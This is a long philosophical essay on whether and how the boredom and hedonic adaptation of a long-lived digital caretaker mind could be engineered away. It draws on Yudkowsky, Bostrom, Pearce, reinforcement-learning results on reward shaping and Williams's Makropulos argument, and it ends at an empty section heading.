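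One commenter objected that the machine stops exploring only because it has exhausted what there was to explore. Any efficient searcher avoids repeating itself while most options are untried, so something like boredom would be useful to almost every mind. This is true, but it doesn't settle what a mind should do once it has made all the useful discoveries. A caretaker that valued novelty only for its practical use would then repeat its best day forever, while one that valued novelty for its own sake would keep looking. The commenter saw no good reason to call a future of practical minds worthless. Another replied that such a future would be boring, that boring things are bad, and that asking why is like asking why water is H2O. That may be the right place to stop asking for reasons, but the reply won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

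### People who repeat themselves happily

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boring or only his own. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they still get money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

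One reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, which carried the essay, asked whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. Their lives may look repetitive only from a distance. Other readers pointed out that people often learn without calling it learning, as football players do when they practise kicks. Someone who plays the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times may notice details that a newcomer would miss, and playing against friends adds variety.

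These replies save the theory by stretching the idea of novelty. One reader who enjoys rewatching *King Kong* explained that there is always something new to notice in it. Another asked whether "novelty" was still the right word if it covered watching the same film repeatedly. Under a definition this broad, the caretaker's hundred-millionth water check might count as new because the ripples are never quite the same, even though Yudkowsky's rule about the colour of the pixels was supposed to exclude such differences.

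Hanson's point is therefore a serious problem for the claim that people value learning for its own sake. It is a smaller problem for the claim that learning is good for them, since people can be content with less than the best. Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and that human boredom probably works differently. But he also calls a steady trickle of novelty a human value. If many humans are happy without it, he is recommending this value to them as well as describing it.

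Another reader worried about how much energy a drive toward novelty would use. Some players are happy with Mario Kart, while others need a new and more complicated game each time, which would take more and more energy to supply. If society split its resources evenly between the two groups, the Mario Kart players could make their half last far longer. Designers face the same choice, because a caretaker that needs constant novelty will take more resources to keep content than one that doesn't.

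### Feeling bored and living a boring life

Someone can be bored by a fascinating life or delighted with a dull one. Bostrom (2024) needs this distinction in *Deep Utopia* because he imagines a "solved world" in which technology meets every practical need and can reshape human nature. Nobody there would have to feel bored, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains the remaining worry that people's feelings of happiness and fulfillment might be a mistake. Bostrom therefore asks of a society that can develop no further, "How objectively boring would such a condition be?"

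He thinks it need not be a monotonous grind, and compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing although the rules that produce them stay the same. Whether this would satisfy Yudkowsky depends on what the patterns contain. Chess has fixed rules too, and a player can learn from new positions for decades. But someone who understands how the mirrors in a toy kaleidoscope work learns nothing from the next pattern, which seems more like a change in the colour of the pixels.

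One of Bostrom's jokes suggests how a life could be objectively boring, even though things are always interesting to somebody. He tells his students that his lectures will probably be less interesting to them than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A xylophone teaches a baby a great deal and an adult almost nothing. How much it teaches depends on what the learner already knows, not on whether she feels bored. If interestingness works like this, the caretaker's pump was interesting in the first year and is uninteresting in the thousandth, even if the caretaker is equally fascinated in both. The idea is still hard to grasp, and Bayesian Investor admits to being confused about it in *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review of the book.

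Interestingness may also be a property of a stretch of life rather than of any moment in it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that we could value the whole sequence of strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, instead of valuing each strawberry separately. Each of the caretaker's days might be as good as a quiet Sunday, and its life looks dull only when we consider all 365 million of them together.

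A life with little novelty could still have a lot of good in it. Bostrom considers the view that a few decades of study would exhaust what one person could find interesting in Shakespeare. Even if that is true, the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be just as valuable as a cup she drank a century earlier. At that rate she would enjoy about 800 million cups in a million years. Astral Codex Ten pictures an aristocrat who reads the paper, has some tea, walks his dog, plays a game and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel. His life isn't fascinating, but nobody thinks his happiness is fake. Someone who thinks this life is good enough for him has to explain why it would become unacceptable after 10,000 years if he still enjoyed it as much.

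### Two posts on editing boredom out

*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people might eventually do without boredom. Boredom has been useful, including for science, but once further progress no longer improved life enough to justify the discomfort, people could remove boredom or choose when to feel it. The post says readers will probably find this alarming, but points out that people already manage their emotions, for example by avoiding company that makes them miserable.

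One commenter felt that living in an unchanging state, or in a repeating cycle of states, was morally equivalent to death. The author asked whether the commenter would accept a way of feeling the thrill of discovery directly if there were no exciting truths left to find. The commenter refused, and would also rather die than take a drug that gave endless happiness. Someone like this values discovery for its own sake and considers the thrill alone worthless.

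*Against Against Boredom* answers the post with a toy model. Let *V*(*t*) be the number of future states that an agent can reach at time *t*, which the model treats as a measure of how well off the agent is. A dead agent can reach none, so its *V* is zero. The agent's feeling, *R*(*t*), depends on whether *V* is rising or falling:

*R*(*t*) = *V*(*t*) − *V*(*t* − 1) + *c*

If the agent's options stop growing, it feels only the constant *c*. The post suggests that humans find an unchanging life so hard to bear because their *c* is well below zero. A designer could make *c* positive, and the agent would then be blissful forever even if its options never grew. The post objects to eliminating boredom because doing so raises *R* without changing *V*, so the agent feels better without being better off.

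The conclusion depends on treating *V* as well-being. A hedonist would say that *R* is well-being and that the designer has greatly benefited the agent. *V* is also a strange measure of well-being, because a caretaker that could arrange its pumps in a billion ways would score higher than one with a few close friends and fewer pumps.

*Utopic Nightmares* replied that boredom makes us pursue *R* at the expense of *V*, because we come to value setbacks for the boost that follows them. In the model, however, setbacks bring no net gain, because the bad feeling when *V* falls and the good feeling when it recovers cancel out, as on the hedonic treadmill. The agent also feels *c* at every moment whatever it does, so *c* can't affect which choices are best unless the agent can choose how long to live. A strongly negative *c* would therefore make the agent miserable without improving its choices.

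*Against Against Boredom* suggests that the discomfort of boredom has a purpose, and compares it to simulated annealing, a way of searching for the highest point in a landscape without seeing all of it. A program that only moves uphill gets stuck on the first hill it climbs. Simulated annealing sometimes moves downhill, accepting a drop of size *d* with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. At a temperature of 2, the program accepts a drop of 1 about 61 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent at 0.2. The comparison shows why a searcher should sometimes accept a change for the worse, but not that staying put must be uncomfortable, since the program decides when to go downhill by drawing a random number.

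It is also hard to know when to stop searching. *Utopic Nightmares* suggests that people in such a future would understand emotions well enough to recognise a local peak. A reader replied that the only way to find out is to move far away from it, and that the landscape may change in the meantime, as it did for the dinosaurs. The author proposed leaving the search to an AI. That might keep people safe, but the reader felt it would make them the AI's pets.

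Another reader saw no need to edit anything. We can protect people from pain without changing their ability to feel it, by giving them a world where nothing painful happens. Similarly, we can protect them from boredom by giving them interesting things to do. This would also satisfy Williams, because the caretaker would stop being bored only when it had no reason to be.

### Attached to boredom because we have it

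*Utopic Nightmares* blames much of the resistance to less easily bored minds on our bias toward what is familiar. Even a reasonably smart person from the past would be horrified by the present. A reversal test can check for this bias. We can ask people who think it would be bad for minds to be less easily bored than humans whether it would be good for minds to be more easily bored. If they reject both changes, they have to explain why humans happen to have about the right amount of boredom. Natural selection shaped our boredom for reproduction in short lives, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were also ideal for a long-lived caretaker.

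Yudkowsky partly answers the question of how easily a mind should get bored. Aliens who got bored much more easily than we do would never play one game long enough to become good at it, and their civilisation would seem chaotic to us. Since too much boredom prevents mastery and too little allows endless repetition, the best level lies in between. But this doesn't show that the human level is best, and humans differ in how easily they get bored. One reader noted that people with ADHD need a faster stream of novelty than others. Another suggested that a range of levels is acceptable, so a mind somewhat less easily bored than the median human might still be worth creating, but one beyond some limit would not. Nobody in the discussion proposed a way to find that limit.

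A long life gives reasons both to weaken and to strengthen the drive toward novelty. A four-year degree takes up a twentieth of an 80-year life. A twentieth of the caretaker's million-year life is 50,000 years, so it could be far more patient than a student. But a discovery is worth more to a mind that has longer to use it, and by that reasoning the caretaker should start its life more restless than any human. Yudkowsky wonders whether having less time left to use discoveries is why people seem to tolerate repetition better as they age. A reader of about sixty or more reported the opposite, saying they tolerated boredom less and had to work harder to find anything new.

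A deeper objection is that a mind built without boredom misses nothing by its own standards. An operation would go against what the commenter who refused to stop caring about discovery already cares about, but a new mind would never have had that concern. Yudkowsky's aliens are perfectly happy with their video game, and he criticises their civilisation from our perspective. His argument therefore bears on which minds are worth creating, but it doesn't show that the aliens are badly off. Someone could agree with all of *In Praise of Boredom* and still think that a caretaker repeating its best day was well above its welfare floor.

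To reach a different verdict, she would have to count novelty or learning as part of welfare, as an objective list theorist might. But nobody thinks an oyster is badly off because it never learns anything. The complaint is more convincing if the caretaker can learn but never gets anything to learn from. The problem would then be its unused abilities, and it would be the same whether or not the caretaker could feel bored.

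### Interest without discomfort

Several of these arguments for boredom support interest in new things rather than boredom itself. Yudkowsky values a preference for new things to learn, and a mind could have that preference without feeling bad when nothing new was available. The model in *Against Against Boredom* requires the agent's options to grow, which they can do at any value of *c*. A caretaker that was always eager for the next subject and never uncomfortable between subjects would satisfy both Yudkowsky's preference and the model's requirement.

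It might not satisfy Williams. In the bare white room, an eager caretaker has nothing to be eager about, and an interest in new things doesn't by itself make it aware that they are missing. It also needs some reaction to their absence, though that reaction might not have to be unpleasant. Perhaps the caretaker could notice that it enjoys the room less than it enjoyed the pond.

Some people believe that achievements mean more if they were hard. Astral Codex Ten notes that a climber can hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and that everyone considers this cheating. Bostrom mentions zones where no machine would rescue a climber who fell. These examples suggest that difficulty and risk can make an activity more meaningful, but they don't show that tedium can. A pianist who enjoyed every scale she practised would play just as well after the same hours as one who found them tedious. She would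 only have shown less perseverance, which requires something unpleasant to overcome. Anyone who admires perseverance has a reason to let the caretaker take on a tedious project if it wants to, but not to make it bored with its work on the pumps, which it never chose.

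## Ways to engineer boredom and adaptation away

A designer who wants the caretaker to stay interested without ever being miserable can change how it feels, what it remembers, what it cares about, or the world it lives in. All these changes have side effects, and some undo themselves.

### Making exceptions

People eat several times a day for decades, and although a particular dish can bore them, eating hardly ever does. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an early essay that his later work on the subject has replaced, Yudkowsky suggests that we are unusually insensitive to this repetition because our ancestors had to keep eating. Designers could make the same exception for the caretaker's water checks and leave the caretaker able to get bored with everything else.

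Yudkowsky also describes a mind whose routine operations run outside its attention, while a monitor passes on anything unusual. The caretaker would then check the water much as we breathe. The danger is that the monitor could miss a slow change. If the salt in the water rose each day by a hundred-millionth of its original level, no day would look different from the day before, but after a million years the water would be more than four times as salty. Boredom might have led the caretaker to test the water anyway.

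Removing boredom altogether would take away one reason to explore and, if Williams is right, a kind of awareness. Without adaptation, every lasting misfortune would keep hurting as much as it did at first. More ambitious proposals therefore keep the signals but change how they feel.

### Gradients of bliss

Pearce wants to raise all of a mind's feelings while keeping the differences between them, an arrangement he calls gradients of bliss. Some situations would still feel better than others, but even the worst would feel good. *Life in the Far North*, an essay from Pearce's own organisation, BLTC, defends this against the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who warned against taking a pill for permanent happiness. Gilbert compares emotion to a compass and says a compass stuck on north is worthless.

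The essay's answer is that feelings can guide behavior without suffering, as long as some feel better than others. Severely depressed people may spend their whole lives below hedonic zero, but some of their days are less terrible than others, so they still have a difference to guide them. Hyperthymic people, whose baseline is unusually high, also have good days and even better ones. David Hume had the same idea in the eighteenth century, writing that a hungry animal need not feel pain because a drop in its pleasure would be enough to send it looking for food.

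Suppose the caretaker feels 2 when the water is clear and −3 when a pipe leaks. If its designers add 5 to every feeling, those feelings become 7 and 2. A leak still makes it feel 5 worse, so it has as much reason to fix the pipe as before. A tranquilist like Gloor might not be satisfied, since a caretaker that feels 2 and longs to feel 7 again still has a craving.

Adding a constant of 5 to the treadmill formula also doesn't guarantee that feelings stay at or above hedonic zero. A sudden loss of 10 takes an adapted caretaker from 5 to −5, and it needs a week to get back above zero. To rule this out, the designers would have to know the worst possible loss in advance. They could instead compress the scale. If feelings used to run from −10 to 10, halving each one and adding 5 gives a range from 0 to 10. Clear water now feels like 6 and a leak like 3.5, a difference of 2.5 instead of 5. A mind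 with coarse perception, like the forager in Rayo and Becker's model, might then miss small differences it used to feel. BLTC would avoid this by cutting off the bad end of the scale and stretching the good end far beyond anything humans know.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "hedonic skew" for the balance of good and bad feeling in a mind's life. They think designers could build digital minds that spend much more of their lives in pleasant states than we do. Such minds could be built with or without gradients, and Gilbert's objection applies only to minds without them.

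### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning can test whether a raised baseline would change what a mind does. An agent that has finished learning picks the action with the highest value, which is the future reward it expects, discounted by γ at each step. If designers add *c* to every reward and the task never ends, every value rises by

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − γ)

With *c* = 5 and γ = 0.9, that is 50. If checking the pump was worth 12 and visiting the pond 9, they are now worth 62 and 59, so the caretaker still checks the pump. Compression doesn't change the choice either. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which actions are best.

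An agent that is still learning has a harder time, because it has to discover the extra 50 separately for every action. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that cycles through three places and gets a reward of 3 on one of the three moves. At γ = 0.99 the places are worth about 101, 99 and 100. Only the differences matter for choosing, and an error of 2 percent could hide them. Naik and colleagues also had an agent manage a queue of jobs, and made new versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best choices were the same in every version, but a standard algorithm learned them at very different speeds.

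One remedy is to have the agent keep a running average of its rewards and subtract it from each new one. The agent then learns from how each reward compares with that average, which deliberately recreates the hedonic treadmill. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), a version of this correction improved, or at least did not harm, the performance of every algorithm tested. The average gains in reward ranged from about 9 to 158 percent on simulated robots and were about 11 percent on Atari video games.

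So a designer might add bliss to the caretaker's rewards and then have to subtract it before the caretaker learns from them. The caretaker keeps the bliss if it feels the rewards as they were before the subtraction, but not if it feels them afterward.

### When the agent can stop

Adding a constant to an agent's reward can change its choices if the agent can end the task. Suppose the caretaker is working on a hopeless repair, with a reward of −1 a day. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 and stopping is worth 0, so it stops. If its designers add 5 to the reward for every day of work, continuing is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, so it never stops. If they also add 5 for every day after it stops, stopping is worth 50, and it correctly stops again. A raised baseline is safe here as long as the caretaker receives it whether it works or stops.

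Programmers often run into this problem. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches an exit, so it learns to leave quickly. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, and leaving sooner no longer improves its score. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a tiny world in which the agent can either keep moving between two places or end the task early. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and quit at once if every reward is −1.

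The effect can keep agents from doing useful work. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents trained on examples of a task. Those given only positive rewards ran until the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked better where agents could end a run only by finishing the task. Where agents could end a run in other ways, those with negative rewards ended it sooner but succeeded less often than those with neutral rewards.

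A modest reward for carrying on can still help. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker got a bonus for every moment it stayed on its feet. It did best with a bonus of 1. With no bonus it had trouble learning to walk at all, and with a bonus of 5 it neglected the other rewards.

The caretaker can keep its baseline when it changes jobs, but not when it is deleted. If it can choose when to end its life, an extra 5 units of pleasure a day might lead it to continue a life it would otherwise have ended. A hedonist would welcome that, because the life has become better. Someone who cares about the caretaker's freedom to leave might worry that its guardians could keep it working indefinitely by giving it a little more pleasure.

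### High hopes instead of low rewards

In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, an aspiration made agents explore by lowering the reward for every familiar place. An agent can explore in exactly the same way without having its rewards lowered if it starts out expecting higher rewards.

Take two agents and an aspiration level ρ. The first agent receives *r* − ρ at each step, and its estimates of the value of every action start at zero. The second receives *r*, and all its estimates start at *K* = ρ / (1 − γ). After each step, the first agent corrects its old estimate by a fraction of this prediction error:

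*r* − ρ + γ × (best next estimate) − (old estimate)

Since the second agent's estimates are higher by *K*, its prediction error is

*r* + γ × (best next estimate + *K*) − (old estimate + *K*)

The two terms with *K* add up to −(1 − γ)*K*, which is −ρ, so the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore correct their estimates by the same amount, and the second agent's estimates stay exactly *K* higher. The agents rank their options identically and, given the same luck, always take the same steps.

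The table shows their first visit to an empty square, with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so *K* = 90. Each agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of its error.

| | With an aspiration | With raised expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the empty square | −0.9 | 0 |
| Prediction error | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| New estimate for this square | −0.09 | 89.91 |
| Estimate for unvisited squares | 0 | 90 |

Both agents now rate the unvisited squares 0.09 higher than this one, so both move on. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves a more general result, which lets the extra expectation differ from place to place and covers every agent whose choices depend only on the differences between its estimates. Wiewiora adds that if an agent's estimates start too low, the time it needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of places and actions. If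 the estimates start high in a world without chance, the time grows far more slowly.

This affects Pearce's plan. If the designers add 5 to every reward but leave the caretaker's initial estimates at zero, the first action it tries gives a reward of 5 while its estimates for all the others are still zero, so it may never try another. Sun and colleagues find that raising rewards makes agents stick with what they know, while lowering them makes agents explore. To cancel the effect of the added constant, the designers would also have to raise the caretaker's initial estimates, by 50 if γ = 0.9.

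Sun and colleagues point out that high expectations also attract an agent to a new place before its first visit, whereas the agent has to visit before it can earn a novelty bonus. This is a reasonable mechanical version of pleasant curiosity. The caretaker goes to the pond because it expects something wonderful there, even if nothing is wrong with the pump.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for this equivalence as unrealistically strict. The equivalence can fail if the task ends, because the value of stopping stays fixed at zero when the other starting estimates are raised. Sun and colleagues extend it to neural networks, but a network that learns that one pump is dull may also lower its estimates for similar pumps it hasn't visited. Dubey and colleagues also tested optimistic starting estimates and concluded that they can't replace an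 aspiration. The algebra shows that they can if the aspiration is constant, the task is endless and the estimates start at exactly ρ / (1 − γ). Different starting estimates, or an aspiration that changes over time, would produce different behaviour.

### If feelings are surprises

The two agents have different rewards but the same prediction errors. If valence depends on reward, the agent with high hopes feels neutral on an empty square, while the agent with an aspiration feels bad. If valence is prediction error, as Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness would suggest, both are equally disappointed, so giving an agent high hopes instead of an aspiration doesn't make it feel better.

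This curiosity can lead to a lot of disappointment. Suppose the hopeful agent is stuck in an empty room where the reward is always zero. Its estimate starts at 90, and each correction is a tenth of the error, so the errors add up to −900 by the time the estimate falls to zero and the disappointment would end.

Raising every reward by *c* also fails if valence is prediction error, because the caretaker soon learns to expect the constant. The designers would have to leave the rewards alone and add the constant to the feeling itself, after the caretaker had calculated its prediction error. The caretaker's learning would not depend on the constant, so the designers could make it as large as they liked. This works only if feelings can be separated from the learning signal, and nobody knows whether they can.

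### Jo Cameron

Differences in mood between people are some evidence that a person can have a high baseline mood without being useless. In Pearce and Joy's interview, Pearce mentions Jo Cameron, an unusually cheerful Scottish woman, and says that scientists should study people like her for the less obvious drawbacks of being naturally happy.

Doctors became interested in Cameron when she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation in her sixties, and they described her case in 2019. She has two genetic changes that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her anandamide level was high, she felt very little pain, and her scores for anxiety and depression were very low. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family, so her cheerfulness hadn't made her passive.

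But Cameron often burned or cut herself without noticing, and sometimes realised she was burning only when she smelled it. She also felt no pain from a badly worn hip, and she was forgetful. Her injuries show a risk of raising the hedonic baseline this way. Pearce wants a mind to feel less good when its hand is on the stove, but Cameron often felt no difference. Her genes seem to have weakened one of the signals that gradients of bliss should preserve.

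One woman's case is weak evidence, especially since her mood and her lack of pain may have the same cause. Her low anxiety also may not protect her from boredom, so we don't know how she would cope with a million years of water checks.

### Pressing the lever

Designers could bypass the caretaker's ordinary pleasures and stimulate its reward system directly. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent a weak electric current into their brains. With the electrode in the right place, rats pressed the lever hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and Olds found that some kept going for a day or longer, until they were exhausted. Pearce says that starving rats will cross an electrified grid to stimulate themselves this way, but won't cross it to get food.

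A few people have had similar electrodes. One patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath pressed the stimulation button up to 1,500 times in three hours. In a case from the 1980s, a woman with an electrode to treat chronic pain stimulated herself for much of the day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

So the urge to stimulate oneself can last far longer than an appetite for food or music. It is less clear whether the pleasure lasts. Someone can want a thing intensely without enjoying it, and later researchers have questioned whether Heath's patients felt much pleasure. The rats' behavior showed only that they wanted to press again. Even if they enjoyed every press, a day or two of pressing is weak evidence about what would happen over a million years.

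In a digital mind, direct stimulation could simply mean fixing the reward at its highest level. If the caretaker gets 10 whatever it does and γ is 0.9, every action is worth 100. It has no reason to prefer mending the pump to watching it break, so Gilbert's objection is correct about this design. If the caretaker gets the 10 only when it presses a lever, it will strongly prefer pressing the lever to doing its work. The stimulation would leave its choices intact only if it came at all times and the ordinary rewards continued on top of it, which would just raise the baseline. Yudkowsky calls direct stimulation the least enlightened course of all, and there is also a practical case against it for a mind that has work to do.

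### Forgetting

Another remedy is to erase the caretaker's memories and leave its feelings unchanged. If the caretaker forgot the pond every thousand years, it could discover the pond a thousand times in a million years, each time with real surprise. It would keep its drive toward novelty and would not need a larger habitat.

Forgetting is a clumsy remedy for adaptation, because designers could reset the caretaker's reference point, which is a single number in the treadmill model, without touching any memories. After a permanent gain of 10, moving the reference point back to its old level every year would give the caretaker nearly 100 units of pleasure a year, or about 100 million over its life, instead of 100 in total. Designers would have to avoid resetting it after a loss, since each reset would cause another 100 units of displeasure.

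To prevent boredom, designers would have to erase the memories themselves, which are hard to separate from things worth keeping. The caretaker might keep its skill with pumps and lose only the memory of using it, as people remember how to swim without remembering every lesson. It would be harder to forget a thousand years of conversations with a friend and keep the friendship. If the friend kept her memories, she would have to start again with a caretaker that no longer knew her.

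Memory erasure also raises a problem of consent. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who agrees to have their memories erased so they can relive an episode of *The X-Files* as its heroine, Scully, without knowing it is a simulation. If Scully then has an unpleasant moment, it is unclear whether someone should bring her out, since the person she used to be agreed to it. Scully might also refuse to take the old memories back, because to her they belong to a stranger. If a caretaker agreed to regular erasures, the same problem would arise for each successor they produced.

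Erasing memories also can't make up for guardians having already let the caretaker's welfare fall below the floor. If they wipe its memory after it has been badly bored for fifty years, it has still been bored for fifty years. Because it could no longer complain, someone else would have to keep a record that the guardians couldn't erase.

### 162,329 table legs

Designers could also leave the caretaker's memories intact and change what interests it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer, who lives as software, does this to himself. Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His exoself, a program that supervises his mind, gives him a new passion at random intervals. Before woodwork, he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, then contributed new results to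 mathematics.

In *Complex Novelty*, from the same series as *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky says this passage horrifies him, although *Permutation City* is his favourite book by Egan. Yudkowsky might carve one table leg if he could learn something from it, but the 162,329th teaches Peer nothing new. He thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. If Peer can make himself love table legs, Yudkowsky argues, he could just as well make himself love noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob in constant ecstasy.

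Several readers defended Peer. One pointed out that nobody forces him to carve. Another said that people can enjoy making things without having to justify it as education, and asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't make even the four legs needed for a table. A third thought that, in the novel, Peer hasn't run out of harder things to do and the exoself merely happened to choose table legs after mathematics and opera.

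If the third reader is right, Peer's life as a whole is far more varied than his time in the workshop suggests. He has spent about eighteen and a half years of working time carving table legs, at an hour each. If each of his passions lasted as long as his study of the brain, he would have about 15,000 of them in a million years, more variety than any human life contains. Yudkowsky's complaint applies more to the workshop years than to Peer's whole life. Similarly, the life of a caretaker that loved pumps for sixty years and then poetry for sixty would be more varied than either period suggests.

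More troubling, Peer has lost interest in the Elysians, the other inhabitants of his world. His exoself can take away his interest in people as easily as his interest in opera. He doesn't mind, because he now prefers to think about table legs, and any mind whose interests someone has rewritten would be just as untroubled. Its contentment after the change is therefore weak evidence that the change was good for it. Peer at least set up his own exoself, but guardians who controlled the caretaker's interests could make it love whatever work they needed.

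Yudkowsky objects to attaching a strong drive to something small and repetitive, but not to rewiring as such. His 2002 essay proposes connecting powerful human drives, such as those for food and sex, to large and difficult problems. The mind would feel mounting excitement as it approached each part of a solution and satisfaction at the end, and the problems would have to vary enough that it almost never met the same pattern twice. He admits that a drive to solve puzzles instead of eating is still arbitrary, but says that the human love of fat is too. Designers can use his objection as a test, although a caretaker that failed it could still feel wonderful.

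### Leaving the mind alone

Enriching the habitat requires no changes to the caretaker, so it raises no questions about consent or lost memories. If something goes wrong, the guardians can change the habitat back.

But the guardians can't keep the caretaker content just by improving its conditions, because its reference point would rise with them. Variety and company would work better, but the guardians would have to keep providing them for a million years, whereas a raised baseline needs no further supplies once installed. If the guardians left, an unaltered caretaker would soon be as bored as the mink in plain cages.

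A very safe habitat might also leave the caretaker with nobody to help. Yudkowsky worries that in a friendly universe nobody would ever save a friend's life. He rejects simulated rescues in which the rescuer is rewired to take the danger seriously, because they come too close to self-delusion. He prefers shared games with goals that some players want badly and can't reach alone. This seems to require that a friend who failed would be unhappy, which a floor at hedonic zero would forbid. Yudkowsky suggests changing the helper instead, so that giving someone a great benefit feels as satisfying as saving them from disaster. With gradients of bliss, a friend who failed might fall from 7 to 2, so the caretaker's help would still matter to her.

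### Selection against contented minds

All these designs assume that the designers can decide which minds exist. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a response to Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will have so much control. He argues that evolution needs only inherited traits that affect how fast their carriers reproduce. The first AI system that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will found a lineage, and if its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially. Their resources will be finite even if they spread through space at nearly the speed of light, so minds with no wish to reproduce will still have to compete with them for energy and room.

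Schwitzgebel argues against the idea that life in Bostrom's solved world would have no purpose, and he doesn't discuss edited feelings. But his argument also applies to them if contented minds reproduce more slowly than restless ones. Even a small difference would be enough, because a lineage that grows 1 percent a year faster than another will outnumber it by about 21,000 to 1 after a thousand years if they start at the same size.

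One reply, from the mathematics of gradients, is that if adding a constant to every feeling leaves a mind's choices unchanged, selection has nothing to act on, and a blissful lineage can compete as well as a miserable one. This applies only to designs that keep behaviour intact. A caretaker that pressed a lever all day would lose to almost any other mind, and Peer would do badly unless his table legs were useful to someone. Even raising every feeling equally could have side effects, such as slower learning or a reluctance to abandon hopeless projects, and selection would act on those. It might also favour happy minds if they tried harder to stay alive.

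BLTC also replies that natural selection will give way to "unnatural" selection, in which parents choose their children's genes in advance and few choose misery. That is plausible for parents, who love their children and have to live with them. But a company ordering ten thousand caretakers might care more about output, and it would have a reason to order restless ones if they got slightly more done.

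A society could also restrict copying. Guaranteeing a welfare floor already requires some control over who creates minds. Schwitzgebel expects such arrangements to be unstable, since a single lineage that escapes control can start the race again. Even a system with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

However, competition need not produce misery. Schwitzgebel notes that evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour loyalty, artistic taste or great benevolence. He also thinks competition would give everyone something difficult and important to do, so nobody would be like a spoiled child with no challenges. A society that shielded its caretakers from competition would protect their edited feelings, but it would have to find them another source of challenge.

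## Williams's argument that an endless life becomes unbearable

A caretaker that felt good all day might still run out of reasons to go on living. Bernard Williams thought this would happen to any human being who lived long enough. In *The Makropulos case*, which began as a lecture in a series on the immortality of the soul, he argued that it is good that we are mortal.

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. A sixteenth-century court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. Each dose lasts 300 years. When we meet her she is 342, has been 42 for three centuries, and no longer enjoys anything. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest. Williams gives these ages, but Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin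 (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, put her at 337. They also note that Williams was 42 when he gave the lecture.

Williams blames Elina's misery on boredom. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character and make sense to her had already happened. He doesn't think a different character would have saved her, since "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all."

### Desires that give a reason to live

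Williams calls a desire conditional if it takes for granted that one will be alive. *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (Gorman, 2016) gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to reach ninety. A categorical desire gives one a reason to live, because death would leave it unfulfilled. Typical examples are the desires to bring up a child or finish a book. The philosopher Connie Rosati points out that the same aim can be of either kind. One novelist wants to stay alive to finish her book, while another only wants something to write while she is alive.

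A person has reason to want a future only if it meets two conditions. She must be the one who lives it (the identity condition), and it must serve some of the aims she has now (the attractiveness condition). A future in which a stranger with her name is happy a thousand years from now fails the identity condition. If she is alive then but cares only about counting blades of grass, that future probably fails the attractiveness condition.

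The whole argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Her character limits her to a finite number of them.
3. Each one ends after a finite time, because she satisfies it or loses interest.
4. So if her character never changes, she eventually has no reason to live, and she becomes permanently bored.
5. If her character changes enough to keep giving her new desires, the later life eventually isn't hers or has nothing to do with what she cares about now.
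6. She has reason to want a future only if it is hers and answers to her present aims.
7. So she has no reason to want to live for ever.

Williams says that an endless life would need something that makes boredom "unthinkable". John Martin Fischer and Hunter Steele find this unfair, because nobody demands it of an ordinary life. Steele thinks any reasonably happy man would gladly accept an endless life in which he was bored no larger a share of the time than he is now. But Williams is worried about what Gorman calls insurmountable boredom, in which a person correctly sees that nothing is left that could interest her. Gorman separates this from fleeting boredom, in which there only seems to be nothing worth doing. An endless life could contain any amount of fleeting boredom and still be worth living.

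### Living without projects

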